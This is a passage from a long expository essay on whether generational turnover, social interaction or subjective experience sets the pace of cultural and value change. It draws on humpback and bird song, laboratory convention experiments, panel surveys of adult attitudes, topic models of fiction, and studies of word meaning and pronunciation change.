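Changes in humpback whale song are hard to explain by generational turnover alone. Males sing songs of 5 to 30 minutes, and most males in a population sing the same one at any given time. In ordinary years the song changes gradually. A sound may split in two or a theme may drop out, and all the males adopt the change. Occasionally an entirely different song replaces the old one, which biologists call a song revolution.

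In the first documented song revolution, the west Australian population's song appeared off east Australia. Only a few whales sang it at first, but within about two years it had replaced the old song. Garland and McGregor report that over the following decade, a series of songs spread east from Australia across the South Pacific, each taking about two years to reach French Polynesia.

Humpbacks live for decades, so newcomers can have replaced only a small part of the population in two years, and the existing singers must have switched songs. Researchers have also recorded whales that seem to be halfway through learning a new song, moving from old themes to new ones where the two sound most alike.

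In corn buntings, a small farmland bird, all the males that share a local dialect change the details of their song from one breeding season to the next. In the Hebrides, researchers who had marked males as nestlings found that none of them sang the previous year's song, even if they had bred successfully that year. This is direct evidence that the males that had sung the old version changed it themselves.

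The pace of change in male song therefore seems to depend on the replacement of individuals in great tits and on interaction between individuals in humpbacks. The most likely reason is that adult humpbacks keep learning. Species vary widely in how much they learn as adults. According to Williams, zebra finches never change their song after learning it early in life, while canaries add new material every year.

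This does not mean that a closed group of humpbacks would have revolutions. All the revolutions that researchers have traced began with a song from another population, probably brought by a small number of migrating males. Mannheim thought fresh contact through migration weaker than the kind that births bring, but among humpbacks a few carriers were enough, because the residents were ready to learn. (They are not always. Some new songs have failed to take hold in French Polynesia.)

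A population with no visitors would change its songs only gradually. Computer models reproduce gradual change when singers make small errors, at a rate of 0.1 or 1 per cent, and prefer novel songs. In corn buntings, the new version of a song probably starts as one male's error early in the season, which neighbours copy as they settle around him. Neither process needs births or immigrants. Gradual change could also eventually make a closed population's songs very different from the originals, since no humpback population is known to have returned to a song after dropping it entirely.

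Humpbacks and corn buntings may be unusual in preferring new songs. Biologists think a novel song helps a male humpback stand out from his rivals. Swamp sparrows tend to copy the most common syllables, which keeps their songs stable. As in the models, a preference for novelty or conformity may affect the pace of change more than the number of opportunities to copy does.

### Human groups with fixed and changing members

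Psychologists can study closed groups, where membership stays the same, or they can keep replacing people who know a task with newcomers who have never seen it. Caldwell and colleagues explain that closed groups are harder to interpret because people improve with practice, so a group may progress without any social learning. Running both designs on the same task helps to show what the newcomers add.

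Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, did this with miniature artificial languages. At the start, every meaning had its own random word, so similar meanings had unrelated words. In the chains, two people learned the language and used it to communicate, and the words they produced became the language that the next pair learned. Over several pairs the language became compositional, meaning that its words acquired reusable parts. For example, all the words for striped things might begin with the same syllable.

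In the comparison condition, the same two people stayed in the laboratory throughout. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* reports that their random language barely changed. It gained no structure, but the pair did not start to confuse its meanings. New learners find a long list of unrelated words hard to memorise, so they tend to make it more regular, though the need to communicate stops them from using one word for everything. A pair who already know the list can understand each other well and have little reason to change it. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* reports that the chain result has held up in a larger replication.

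This is weaker evidence for the generational clock than it looks on its own, because the closed condition had only two people, with a fixed set of things to talk about. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), in *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, changed both features by having groups of four talk in alternating pairs about a growing number of new scenes. Compositional languages developed even though nobody joined or left. The participants kept meeting scenes they had no word for, and each had to make sense to several partners, so a list of unrelated words would soon become hard to use even for the people who invented it.

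The language, then, needed some pressure to be easy to learn. Naive learners supply that pressure, but so do new topics and a wider circle of partners. Spike and colleagues' simulations supported this, since groups of agents that forgot or deleted some of their past did not need any members to die. Real closed groups also run into new topics. For example, a polar crew dealing with an unfamiliar machine will need to talk about its parts, even if no new member arrives.

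The newcomers also may not cause much divergence. *Emerging Grounded Shared Vocabularies Between Human and Machine* explains that structure grows in these chains because languages adapt to the biases of human learners. Two separated groups of human learners should have much the same biases, so turnover would push both languages towards regularity. The groups might end up with different syllables for "striped", but some of the change would be in the same direction.

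Turnover can also leave an arbitrary custom intact. Caldwell and Smith (2012), in *Cultural evolution and perpetuation of arbitrary communicative conventions in experimental microsocieties*, had people communicate by drawing. Some groups kept the same members, while in others newcomers gradually replaced the original members. The drawings developed into a shorthand that an outsider would find hard to read, but newcomers could learn it and keep using it.

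### How quickly a closed group settles a custom

A closed group can agree very quickly on a custom when no option is better than another. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The spontaneous emergence of conventions*, matched people online in pairs and rewarded them when both typed the same name for a pictured face. The groups had 24 to 96 members, who could not see what the group as a whole was doing. When any member could be paired with any other, the whole group settled on one name within a few dozen rounds. When people were paired only with the same few neighbours, different names survived in different parts of the network, much as they did on Lipowska and Lipowski's grid.

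Pairs can build a way of communicating from nothing. *The emergence of consensus* describes an experiment in which pairs of people in separate places had to meet in the same room of a simple on-screen building. They could communicate only through a sliding pad that made writing impossible. They developed sets of distinct signs, and new signs tended to build on existing ones.

Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, studied how fast a pair settles on a convention and what happens when a newcomer arrives. Two students who were not allowed to communicate repeatedly saw two coloured squares from a set of seven colours, and scored points when they both chose the same one. They could succeed by sharing a ranking of the colours and always choosing the higher-ranked colour. Of 40 pairs of students, 19 arrived at a shared ranking during the first session of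 294 trials.

Pairs who knew the scoring rule took about 150 trials on average to get there, and pairs who had to work it out took about 70, the opposite of what the researchers expected. At the pace of these sessions, that is roughly 5 to 15 minutes. The rankings that pairs settled on agreed only weakly with one another. So 19 pairs of students from the same university, given the same task, soon developed different customs without anyone leaving a pair.

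Among pairs who could not see each other's screens, the order of the colours then hardly changed over the next 100 trials. A person who abandons a shared ranking alone only loses points, so further rounds give neither partner a reason to switch. The number of rounds is therefore a good guide to how soon a custom appears but a poor one to how much it changes afterwards.

Mohan and Biro then invited players from the successful pairs to return. Twenty-one came back, between 6 and 18 weeks after their first visit, and each played with a newcomer. The new pairs reached a convention sooner than beginners had, but they didn't settle on the returning player's old ranking. Replacing one member seems to have been enough to change the convention, while the skill of forming one carried over. But the returning players may simply have forgotten part of their rankings. No original pairs came back together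 after the same gap, so the experiment can't separate the newcomer's influence from the passage of time.

Customs should be harder to disrupt in larger groups, since a newcomer who meets ten people with the same custom has good reason to adopt it. Mohan and Biro took their game from a study of captive baboons, which played in constantly changing pairs and came to share one ranking across the whole population. A new baboon in that population would have found every partner using the same ranking.

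### What this implies for values

Change depended on newcomers where established members could no longer revise their behavior or had no reason to. The captive tits had a habit that still earned them food, adult great tits had largely finished learning songs, and Kirby's pairs had a language that already worked. Interaction among existing members was enough to produce change where adults kept relearning, as in humpback and corn bunting song, and where a group had not yet settled on a convention, as with the name for a face. The type of trait mattered less than whether learners were able to revise it and had reason to. Changes in song depended on newcomers in great tits but not in humpbacks or corn buntings. Changes in the structure of an artificial language depended on newcomers in some experiments but not others, according to how many partners and new topics the speakers had.

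Whether a group's values would need newcomers to change thus depends on how far adults keep revising theirs. Laboratory groups cannot measure this, one reason being that the customs in these experiments differ in kind from values. Mohan and Biro separate conventions, which help people to coordinate, from norms, which deal with conflicts between a person's own interest and the good of the group and which people often enforce with rewards or punishments. Sweden changed a convention in 1967, when it moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight. The switch took a huge amount of planning, but it didn't require drivers to change their minds about right and wrong. Students who switch from one ranking of colours to another in an experiment have even less at stake.

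Newcomers in laboratory experiments also differ from the people they replace mainly in not knowing a made-up language or the rules of a game. Both groups grew up in the same society at about the same time. Such an experiment can therefore show what happens when a group loses its knowledge of a task, but not what happens when people who remember a war are replaced by people who have only heard about it.

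The sessions are also far too short to test the subjective-time clock. The colour game lasted about an hour at most, and even the captive tits had only 28 days after the researchers unblocked the door. Evidence that a closed group keeps its ranking of colours for 100 trials doesn't show whether it would keep its idea of a decent marriage for 100 years. The tits became more stubborn with each day of practice, and people may become more stubborn in their moral views too. But people also have children, fall ill, regret things and think them over, none of which can happen between two rounds of a game. Testing whether such experiences change adults' values requires following the same adults for years.

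## Surveys that question the same people again

Surveys have run long enough to cover large changes in values. The General Social Survey has questioned samples of Americans since 1972, when more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question. Either many adults had changed their minds, or people with the old view had died and been replaced by younger people with a different one. Replacement would favour the generational clock, while adults changing their minds would favour the interaction clock or the subjective-time clock, unless outside events were responsible.

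### Age, period and cohort

Survey researchers sort the possible causes into three kinds. An age effect comes from growing older, a period effect comes from a change that reaches people of all ages at once, and a cohort effect comes from when people were born. But a person's age is always the survey year minus the year of birth. As Vaisey (2023) explains in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, this leaves only two real variables from which to estimate three effects.

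Suppose a survey questions different people each time and finds these (invented) shares in favour of mothers having jobs:

| Survey year | People aged 30 | People aged 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 50% (born 1960) | 40% (born 1940) |
| 2010 | 60% (born 1980) | 50% (born 1960) |

Two explanations fit all four figures exactly. In the first, nobody changes their mind as an adult, and each cohort is 10 points more favourable than the one born 20 years earlier. In the second, the year of birth makes no difference. Events between 1990 and 2010 made everyone 10 points more favourable, while ageing from 30 to 50 makes people 10 points less favourable, so people born in 1960 gain 10 points, lose 10 and stay at 50 per cent.

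So do countless mixtures of the two. If one adds some amount k per year to the age effect, subtracts k from the period effect and adds k to the cohort effect, the predictions change by

k × (age − survey year + birth year) = 0.

Repeating the survey more often doesn't help, because the bracket is zero for everyone in every year. Yet the two explanations lead to different results for a group whose members never aged. The group's opinion would stay where it was if only cohorts mattered, but if age and events mattered, it would rise by 10 points in 20 years, provided the same events reached the group.

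Researchers can separate age, period and cohort effects only by adding assumptions. In one of his models, Vaisey treats the effect of age as a smooth curve and period and cohort effects as random draws, then estimates which of the two vary more. He reports that about 85 per cent of the change in views on interracial marriage came from cohort replacement. That figure may well be right, but it depends partly on the assumptions.

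A panel survey, which questions the same people again, does not fully solve the problem, since its members also grow a year older every year. But it can show which individuals changed their answers, which fresh samples cannot. The people born in 1960 might stay at 50 per cent because none of them changed, or because equal numbers changed in each direction. If events and ageing pushed in opposite directions, they would be unlikely to cancel out in every person, so a panel should contain some people who changed. With three or more interviews, researchers can also see whether the changes last. However, panels usually cover less time. The General Social Survey's panels ran for four years each, compared with about five decades for its repeated samples.

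### Settled dispositions and active updating

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, set out two accounts of how an adult answers the same question year after year. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, and anything that moves an answer away from it is temporary:

answer now = baseline + disturbance.

In the active updating model, the disturbance becomes part of the person's view:

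answer now = previous answer + disturbance.

One of the survey's questions is whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who does not work. Suppose a man doubts it until his daughter goes back to work and the grandchildren thrive. If his disposition is settled, he may give a more favourable answer that year but will later return to his old one, whereas if he is updating, his new opinion is the starting point for his next answer. Neither model requires him to think the matter through.

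People with settled dispositions can still give inconsistent answers. Someone with hardly any opinion, who answers almost at random around a fixed average, also counts as settled. Researchers therefore can't tell the models apart by how much answers change between two interviews, but they can if they add a third interview.

Suppose everyone in two towns of 1,000 people answers the same yes-or-no question three times. In the first town, nobody's view changes, but one answer in ten is wrong because of a misunderstanding or a passing mood. In the second, everyone answers accurately, but 18 per cent of people change their minds between one interview and the next. In both towns, about 180 people will give a second answer that differs from their first.

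Of the 180 changers in the first town, 90 gave a wrong answer at the first interview and 90 at the second. At the third interview, 81 of the first 90 will repeat their second answer, because it was their real view, but only 9 of the other 90 will, so half of the 180 repeat it in total. In the second town, 82 per cent of the changers, or about 148, will repeat their second answer. So if views are settled, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, but if people update, the second predicts it better.

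Kiley and Vaisey measure this with the equation

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight that goes to the second answer. If φ is 0.5, the first two answers are equally informative, as in the first town. If φ is 1, the first answer adds nothing once the second is known. With α at 0 and β at 1, for someone who answers 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale, the settled model predicts a third answer of 3 and the updating model predicts 4.

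### What four years of answers show

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from three panels that ran between 2006 and 2014. Each panel interviewed the same adults three times, about two years apart. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions, about 40 per cent. Most estimates of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Its φ was 0.62, higher than that of three-quarters of the questions. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews, and 147 of those kept the new answer at the third. If all views were settled, about 129 would have kept it. Kiley and Vaisey find evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample.

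That count is probably too low, because the 129 people expected to keep their new answer by chance already include about half of those who really changed. If every real change lasted, 37 real changers plus half of the other 220 would give the observed 147. But 37 people are only 1.6 per cent of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, most questions had lasting change in less than 1 per cent of people over two years, and none had it in more than 5 per cent, so the figures would be small even if doubled.

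Going to church, going to bars, belonging to a political party and owning a gun were exceptions, with relatively high values of φ. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that something outside the person helps these changes last. Someone who joins a church makes friends who expect to see her there on Sunday, and a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it.

In other cases, what people were judging had changed. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of all, but the evidence of updating came from the 2008 to 2012 panel, in which φ was 0.95 and a new president took office between the first two interviews. In the 2010 to 2014 panel, with the same president throughout, φ was 0.57. People may have applied the same standards to a different president, in which case their values had not changed. Changes in answers about public spending and job prospects may have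 similar causes, since the period included a recession.

Gay rights are the clearest case of adults revising a moral view. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed updating, in years when the issue was very prominent and leading politicians changed their positions. Support for legalising marijuana also rose in those years, but individuals showed little sign of updating, so most of the rise probably came from younger generations replacing older ones. Kiley and Vaisey point out that public attention is limited, so only a few views could change in this way in any one period.

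A few questions don't fit any of these explanations, including those about the ideal number of children and whether children should obey adults or think for themselves. Having children may have changed some people's answers. But more than half of the questions about gender, family, race, sex, civil liberties and confidence in institutions showed no updating. Except for confidence in institutions, these topics are the closest to the norms and values that matter most for cultural drift.

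Two weaknesses in the test could hide change. Mistakes in recording or understanding answers look just like temporary changes of mind and pull φ towards 0.5. The constant α also absorbs any shift that everybody makes together. If all the parents in a panel became slightly more lenient over four years, that would be a cultural change, but φ would not show it.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, partly addressed the second weakness. They analysed the same 183 questions separately in each panel, which gave 536 sets of data, and used models that could include or exclude a shift in the average answer. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of the sets and the updating model in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. The settled model clearly fitted better in all three panels for 69 questions. The updating model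 did so for only three, all about behaviour: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar.

They then tried a stricter model, which allowed no lasting change in individuals and no shift in the average. It fitted 83 per cent of the sets acceptably and 53 per cent well. So on most questions there was probably little shared change for the earlier test to miss, at least within four years. A slow shift over several decades could still be too small to notice in that time.

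Vaisey and Kiley infer that change that comes from new cohorts replacing old ones must "necessarily be slower than that implied by simple population models of social learning". As a rough illustration, suppose people stay in the adult population for 60 years, so that a sixtieth of it is replaced each year. If 40 per cent of present adults favour a reform, 70 per cent of each year's new adults do, and nobody changes their mind, support rises by half a point a year and takes 20 years to reach 50 per cent. In the copying models, by contrast, a group of 100 people who recopied one another weekly could go from an even split to unanimity in little more than a year.

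The results also fit poorly with a version of the interaction clock that counts conversations. Most people talk to others thousands of times in four years. Vaisey and Kiley argue that if changes in people's social circles lead to lasting changes in their attitudes, this happens too rarely to detect on most issues. But people's friends often already agree with them, so talk may help keep their views in place. The panels can't show what talk would do in a small group that had already begun to move away from its old views.

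### What longer panels add

Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objected that four years may be too short a time. He used six long-running panels from five countries, with some of the data covering 36 years, and 428 measures of attitudes, values and other parts of what sociologists call personal culture. His life course adaption model gives each person a straight line with its own starting level and slope, so people can begin with lasting differences from early life and still move steadily in different directions.

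In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) found that this model fitted best for 297 of the measures and the settled model for 112, with the rest inconclusive. Lersch concludes that people change lastingly as they move through life, although the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. The changes averaged about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would take a person from the middle to about the 53rd percentile. Fifty years of change at the same rate and in the same direction would take that person to about the 64th, a noticeable but modest shift.

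Lersch attributes lasting change to new experiences, such as those that come with a new social role, but Edelmann and colleagues note that he did not measure those experiences directly. His results show that many adults change over the years, but they are weaker evidence about why.

Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, argue that the two sides largely agree on the facts. They think it is more useful to ask how much adults change than whether they do. Across 609 questions from seven panels, they separated three kinds of variation: stable differences between people, steady change within people, and everything else, including mistakes and passing moods. They then calculated

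ω = steady change ÷ (steady change + stable differences).

On average, ω was just under 10 per cent, and it was not above 26 per cent for any question. It tended to be high for life satisfaction, personal finances and confidence in particular leaders, and very low for religious identification, gender roles and civil liberties. A later version of the paper, with 610 questions, reaches the same general conclusion.

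The calculation counts everything that happened before the first interview as a stable difference, which for a 60-year-old includes four decades of adult life, so it doesn't show that 90 per cent of the differences between adults date from childhood. For most questions, ω also rose when the researchers used more years of data. And because the model assumes that views change in a straight line, it treats a view that someone held for ten years and then gave up largely as fluctuation. The figure of 10 per cent therefore describes panels of a certain length, and a mind that lived much longer than any panel lasts could change far more.

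For humans, though, the panels give fairly strong support to the view that generational turnover sets the pace of change in many values. Adults do change their views, but slowly enough that the arrival of new adults with different views can easily have a larger effect. This depends on adults staying as settled as they are now, and whether they would under other conditions depends on why they settle.

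### Why adults settle

There are three main explanations for why people change less as they get older. The brain may become less able to change as it ages, accumulated experience may give each new event less weight, or people may settle because their jobs, families and friendships do. In ordinary lives all three happen together, so they are hard to separate. Only the first depends on biological ageing, so the other two could also apply to a mind that never ages.

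None of the surveys above measured people's brains, so they give only indirect evidence about ageing. In Kiley and Vaisey's results, all evidence of updating disappeared after the age of 30 on some questions, including whether people call themselves liberal or conservative and whether they think most people can be trusted. This could mean that an early period of flexibility ends, as it seems to in great tits learning their songs.

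But a general loss of flexibility should affect all topics, and the age pattern varied a great deal between them. Of the 108 questions that showed any updating, only 22 showed a consistent difference between younger and older people. On eight of those, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people updated more. When people changed political party, the change lasted, whatever their age. In a personality study reported by the psychology news site PsyPost, older participants generally changed more than younger ones after certain life events. An older brain may need a stronger prompt to change, but these results make it unlikely that ageing alone explains why adults settle.

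The second explanation is accumulated experience. If an opinion is roughly the average of all a person's past impressions, each new impression counts for less than the one before. The same thing happened to the simulated agents as their urns filled with old memories. Vaisey suggests something similar when he compares cohorts to priors, the beliefs a person holds before seeing new evidence.

Some of the survey results fit this explanation well. People may change their views on living with ageing parents late in life because they had little reason to think about it earlier. Experience of the subject, rather than age, would then settle their views. Edelmann and colleagues also found that college graduates changed less than other people on more than 80 per cent of the General Social Survey questions. They suggest that college may fix people's views by giving them information early that others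 get later. The comparison is not conclusive, because graduates also differ from other people in ways such as age and social class.

In *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, Kiley (2021) studied several panel surveys and found that people's attitudes often vary a lot in the short term but are stable on average over the long term. He thinks that people take in varied considerations when young, and that lasting ways of thinking, probably formed at that age, limit what later circumstances can change. Unlike in simple averaging, the timing of experiences matters as well as their number. If he is right, the first twenty years of experience might shape a mind more than the next thousand.

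*Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, a long-term study of adults' values, found that stability increased with age on some scales. Its results were also consistent with the idea that people learn to give more weight to inclusive values over time. If so, experience may push many people's values in the same direction while making each person's values harder to change. That would give some support to the subjective-time clock.

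But simple averaging doesn't fully explain why updating seemed to stop at 30 on some questions. With averaging alone, change would slow gradually, and a 31-year-old would update only slightly less than a 29-year-old. Something else may have been involved, or smaller changes may have continued after 30 that the test could not detect.

If social roles keep adults' attitudes settled, a change of role should unsettle them. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, tested this with four panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. He looked at six events: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. For each event, he compared changes in the answers of people who went through it with changes over the same years in the answers of similar people who had not. This comparison cancels out anything that affected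 both groups equally, such as an election.

He measured 40 political opinions on scales from 0 to 1. The median effect of an event was 0.01. Only 43 of the 240 effects were statistically distinguishable from zero, and the median of those was 0.03. The main exception was a first job, after which views on immigration moved by 0.08 to 0.10 and trust in other people fell. But people who started work late did not show a similar pattern, so the effect may have more to do with being young than with having a job.

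Keskintürk fitted a separate line to each person's answers and found a median movement of 0.14 over the course of these panels, though some of that must be noise. The six events therefore seem to explain little of the movement. As Keskintürk acknowledges, they may still have had opposite effects on different people. If parenthood makes some people more conservative and others less, the average effect could be close to zero. Such changes would matter for understanding individuals but would do little to shift the views of a whole group.

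Life events have clearer effects on personality than on political opinion. Bühler, Orth and colleagues (2023), in *Life Events and Personality Change*, combined 44 studies and found reliable but fairly small effects. Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2024) analysed seven panels with 196,256 people and also found several consistent changes. So new roles change adults somewhat, but there is little evidence that they change political values much. Kiley and Vaisey's results on churchgoing and party membership suggest that roles may be better at preserving a change than at starting one.

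Edelmann and colleagues leave open whether adults rarely meet situations that would change them, or meet such situations but are unable or unwilling to change. The shift on gay rights is evidence that rarity is at least part of the explanation, because many adults revised a moral view when the issue became hard to ignore. In any four-year panel survey before then, their views would have looked settled, even though they could change.

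## Records of writing and speech

No panel survey has run for a century, but the dated records that novelists and politicians leave of their habits together cover several generations. One person's records sometimes span forty years or more. These records show what authors wrote about, what speakers meant by a word and, since the spread of sound recording, how people pronounced it, but they contain few direct answers about values.

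### A century of fiction

Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, analysed 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same passages. Theirs had 200 topics and measured how much of each book belonged to each one. One topic includes "horse", "rode" and "riding", and another consists largely of contractions such as "don't".

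The researchers then tested whether a book's publication year or its author's birth year better predicted how prominent a topic would be in the book. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old both publish novels in 1930. If writers change with the times, the two novels should use much the same topics. If writers keep the habits of their youth, the older author's novel should look more like other books by people born around 1865, whenever those came out. Birth year was the better predictor for 54.7 per cent of the variation that time could explain.

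As in the surveys, birth year, publication year and age can't all vary independently, so this figure depends partly on the model. Underwood and colleagues therefore tried two alternatives. They got 56.5 per cent when they left out the author's age, which explained little anyway, and 49.3 per cent when they scored the model only on its predictions for authors it had not been fitted to. "About half" is a fair summary of the three figures.

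But it is about half of a fairly small amount. For most topics, time explained less than 5 per cent of the differences between individual books, since two novels from the same year can be as different as a western and a love story. The highest figure was 37 per cent, for satire and cynical comedy of the late twentieth century. Time would explain much more of the variation in a topic's yearly average, which is closer to what matters for cultural drift.

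The topics also differed enormously from one another:

| Topic | Birth year's share of the variation that time explains | Differences between books that time explains |
|---|---|---|
| War, mostly the Second World War | 5% | 4.8% |
| Automobiles | 12% | 4.3% |
| Sexuality and erotica | 34% | 13.0% |
| Religion, mostly Protestant | 43% | 1.8% |
| Marriage | 78% | 3.2% |
| Moral obligation, late 19th century | 81% | 12.9% |
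| Horse-drawn transport | 94% | 1.8% |

Writers of all ages wrote about the war when it came, and apparently about cars too. But horses seem to have disappeared from fiction mainly as the writers who had grown up with them stopped publishing. If so, a culture can take up new things at the pace of outside events but drop old ones more gradually, as one generation replaces another.

The topics closest to norms changed in different ways. The language of moral obligation declined as younger authors replaced those who used it, while the change in writing about sex came more from authors of all ages changing together. The law may partly explain this difference. For much of this period, publishers risked prosecution over explicit scenes whatever the author's age, and once the courts became more lenient, authors of any age could publish them.

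Topic models pick up some of a book's form as well as its subject matter, which partly answers the objection that they measure only a shallow part of literary culture. Underwood and colleagues found that topics alone could distinguish, about 80 per cent of the time, collections of short stories from novels published in the same years, partly because novels use more words for family and the passage of time. But topics still can't show whether an author who writes about marriage approves of it.

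Authors also changed during their careers, and their changes were more lasting than those of the survey respondents. Underwood and colleagues fitted versions of the settled and updating models to sets of three works by the same author, spaced a little over three years apart on average. The updating model fitted better for 128 topics and the settled model for 57, almost the reverse of the survey result. For nearly all of those 128 topics, the better-fitting model also gave each author a lasting personal tendency, so authors could keep a recognisable style while they changed. But the pace of change fell steeply with age. Writers who kept working for another century might keep changing too, though probably much less per decade than when they were young.

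Generational replacement also changes writing only if something makes each generation different from the last. People born in 1900 presumably wrote differently from people born in 1870 because they had grown up with different books, schools and machines. If so, replacement brought changes from the outside world into fiction some decades later, but didn't create them. A sealed community that went on having children might change much less from one generation to the next, because its children would grow up with much the same things as their parents.

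It is also unclear whether the writers or the book trade kept old styles going. Vaisey, who co-wrote the study, leaves open whether cohort effects are developmental or institutional. A crime writer of sixty may be able to write something else, but her publisher and readers want another crime novel. An explanation based on age would apply only to minds that age, whereas a reputation could hold back any mind that lives among people who remember its earlier work.

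*Latent Structures of Intertextuality in French Fiction* (2024) compared about 12,000 novels and found traces of both influences. Each novel most resembled those published around the same time, as one would expect if authors follow the current style. But novels were more like those from 30 years before than those from 15 years before. A 45-year-old author was 15 when the older books came out, and the paper suggests that authors carry the influence of what they read in their formative years.

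### Newcomers, leavers and authors who change

Schmidt (2011), in *Age cohort and Vocabulary use*, starts from the fact that both the words in print and the people writing them change. The preprint *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* tries to measure how much of the change in words comes from the change in writers. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary theory, to divide the change in a topic into three parts: established authors changing what they write, new authors arriving, and old authors leaving.

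The bookkeeping can be done in a simplified form. Suppose 100 authors are active, and ten of them retire and ten others replace them. Let the 90 who stay devote a share s₁ of their pages to cars before the change and s₂ afterwards, while those who leave devoted l and the newcomers devote e. The change in the average is then

(s₂ − s₁) + 0.1 × (e − s₂) + 0.1 × (s₁ − l).

If authors who stay go from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent, those who leave had 1 per cent and those who arrive have 4 per cent, the average rises by 0.39 percentage points. Of this rise, 0.10 comes from change among the authors who stay, 0.19 from arrivals and 0.10 from departures.

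The preprint first tried the method on simulated data, where the right answer was known, then applied it to more than 23,000 books in English. Turnover had a stronger effect than change within individual authors, and arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures. A conference abstract of the same title, based on 140,000 books published between 1870 and 1970, also describes turnover as a key driver of many trends, but adds that some clearly spread among authors by social learning.

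The great tit experiment could not separate the effect of adding naive birds from that of removing experienced ones. In fiction, adding newcomers seems to matter more. In simulations, the difference came from the unequal lengths of authors' careers. Presumably many of those who leave in any year wrote a book or two and gave up. They arrived recently themselves, so their departure does little to remove old habits. If no author retired, fiction might therefore still change a good deal through its newcomers, although their share of the total would shrink as old authors accumulated.

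"Funeral" is a loose word here, since most authors leave by ceasing to publish. Authors likewise arrive when they first publish, not when they are born, so someone who publishes a first novel at 60 counts as a newcomer in this calculation but as a member of an old cohort in Underwood and colleagues' model. The two methods would go wrong in different ways, so their broad agreement is mildly reassuring.

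### Word meanings in Congress

The meanings of words seem to change quite differently. In *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon*, Kamath, Yang and colleagues (2025) used more than 7.9 million speeches given in the United States Congress between 1873 and 2010. Each speech has a known date and a speaker of known age, from 25 to 100.

Researchers studying more than a century of political speeches chose about 100 words that were likely to have changed in meaning, such as "articles". To find out which meaning a speaker had in mind, they hid the word and had a language model guess what could fill the gap. If the best guesses were "items", "things" and "goods", the speaker probably meant objects, whereas "papers", "stories" and "reports" suggested pieces of journalism. The researchers grouped the guesses by meaning and dropped meanings whose frequency hardly changed,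 which left 163 meanings of 81 words. According to McGill University's *Analysis of more than a century's worth of political speeches challenges theory* (2025), "articles" still commonly meant objects in the 1940s, but since about the 1970s it has mainly referred to news stories.

Kamath and colleagues then estimated how far older speakers lagged behind. Leaving aside differences between individual speakers and sessions, their model is

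chance of using a meaning = F(year − α × age),

where F is a smooth curve fitted to each meaning. If α is 0, age makes no difference and everybody changes together. If α is 1, the bracket is year minus age, which is the year of birth, so each speaker keeps the usage of his or her generation for life. For values in between, a speaker who is 20 years older than a colleague sounds as someone of the colleague's present age did 20 × α years ago.

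The average α was 0.13, which corresponds to a lag of about two and a half years, compared with 20 years for a purely generational change. Nine-tenths of the statistically significant estimates lay between −0.09 and 0.39. The highest of these correspond to a lag of about eight years, and the negative ones mean that older speakers were slightly ahead, as they were in calling a country a "satellite" of another. The speakers who used the word "outstanding" most also changed over their careers, with most of them using it less and less to mean "still remaining", as in an outstanding debt.

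Members of Congress are an odd sample for this purpose. They spend their days listening to one another, they have strong reasons to sound up to date, and many have younger staff who help write their speeches. Kamath and colleagues point out that the sample leaves out adolescents, who usually lead changes in language, and that politicians have similar backgrounds. Teenagers may have used some of these meanings for years before the youngest member of the House did.

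A further difficulty, which may matter more, is that a meaning everyone already knows can become more common because the agenda has changed. One of the 163 meanings is "forgiveness" in the financial sense. When Congress debates debt relief, members of all ages will use the word that way, and the method will record a change in meaning that people of all ages took part in. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts could be part of what they measured. The true lag for a new usage might well be longer when the subject stays the same.

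Even so, it would have to be much longer for the generational clock to explain changes in word meanings. The result doesn't show which of the other clocks sets the pace. Usage that follows the calendar year could come from members of Congress copying one another in debate, or from newspapers and new technologies reaching all of them at once. The amount of talk in Congress and the number of events both rise year by year, so their effects are again hard to separate.

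### Why pronunciation changes more slowly

Linguists have long studied sound changes by recording old and young people in the same year and treating the older people's speech as a record of how people used to speak. This works only if adults keep the pronunciation they grew up with. To check, researchers have gone back to the same speakers years later.

Montreal French gave them a good opportunity, because over the second half of the twentieth century its "r" moved from the tip of the tongue to the back of the mouth. In 2007 the linguists Gillian Sankoff and Hélène Blondeau published a comparison of recordings that the same Montrealers had made at different ages. Most kept the "r" they had started with, but a minority moved towards the new one as adults. Kamath and colleagues describe the wider literature on speech in much the same way: most adults preserve their habits, and some join a change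 in progress. (Adults who winter together in Antarctica may also shift their accents slightly.)

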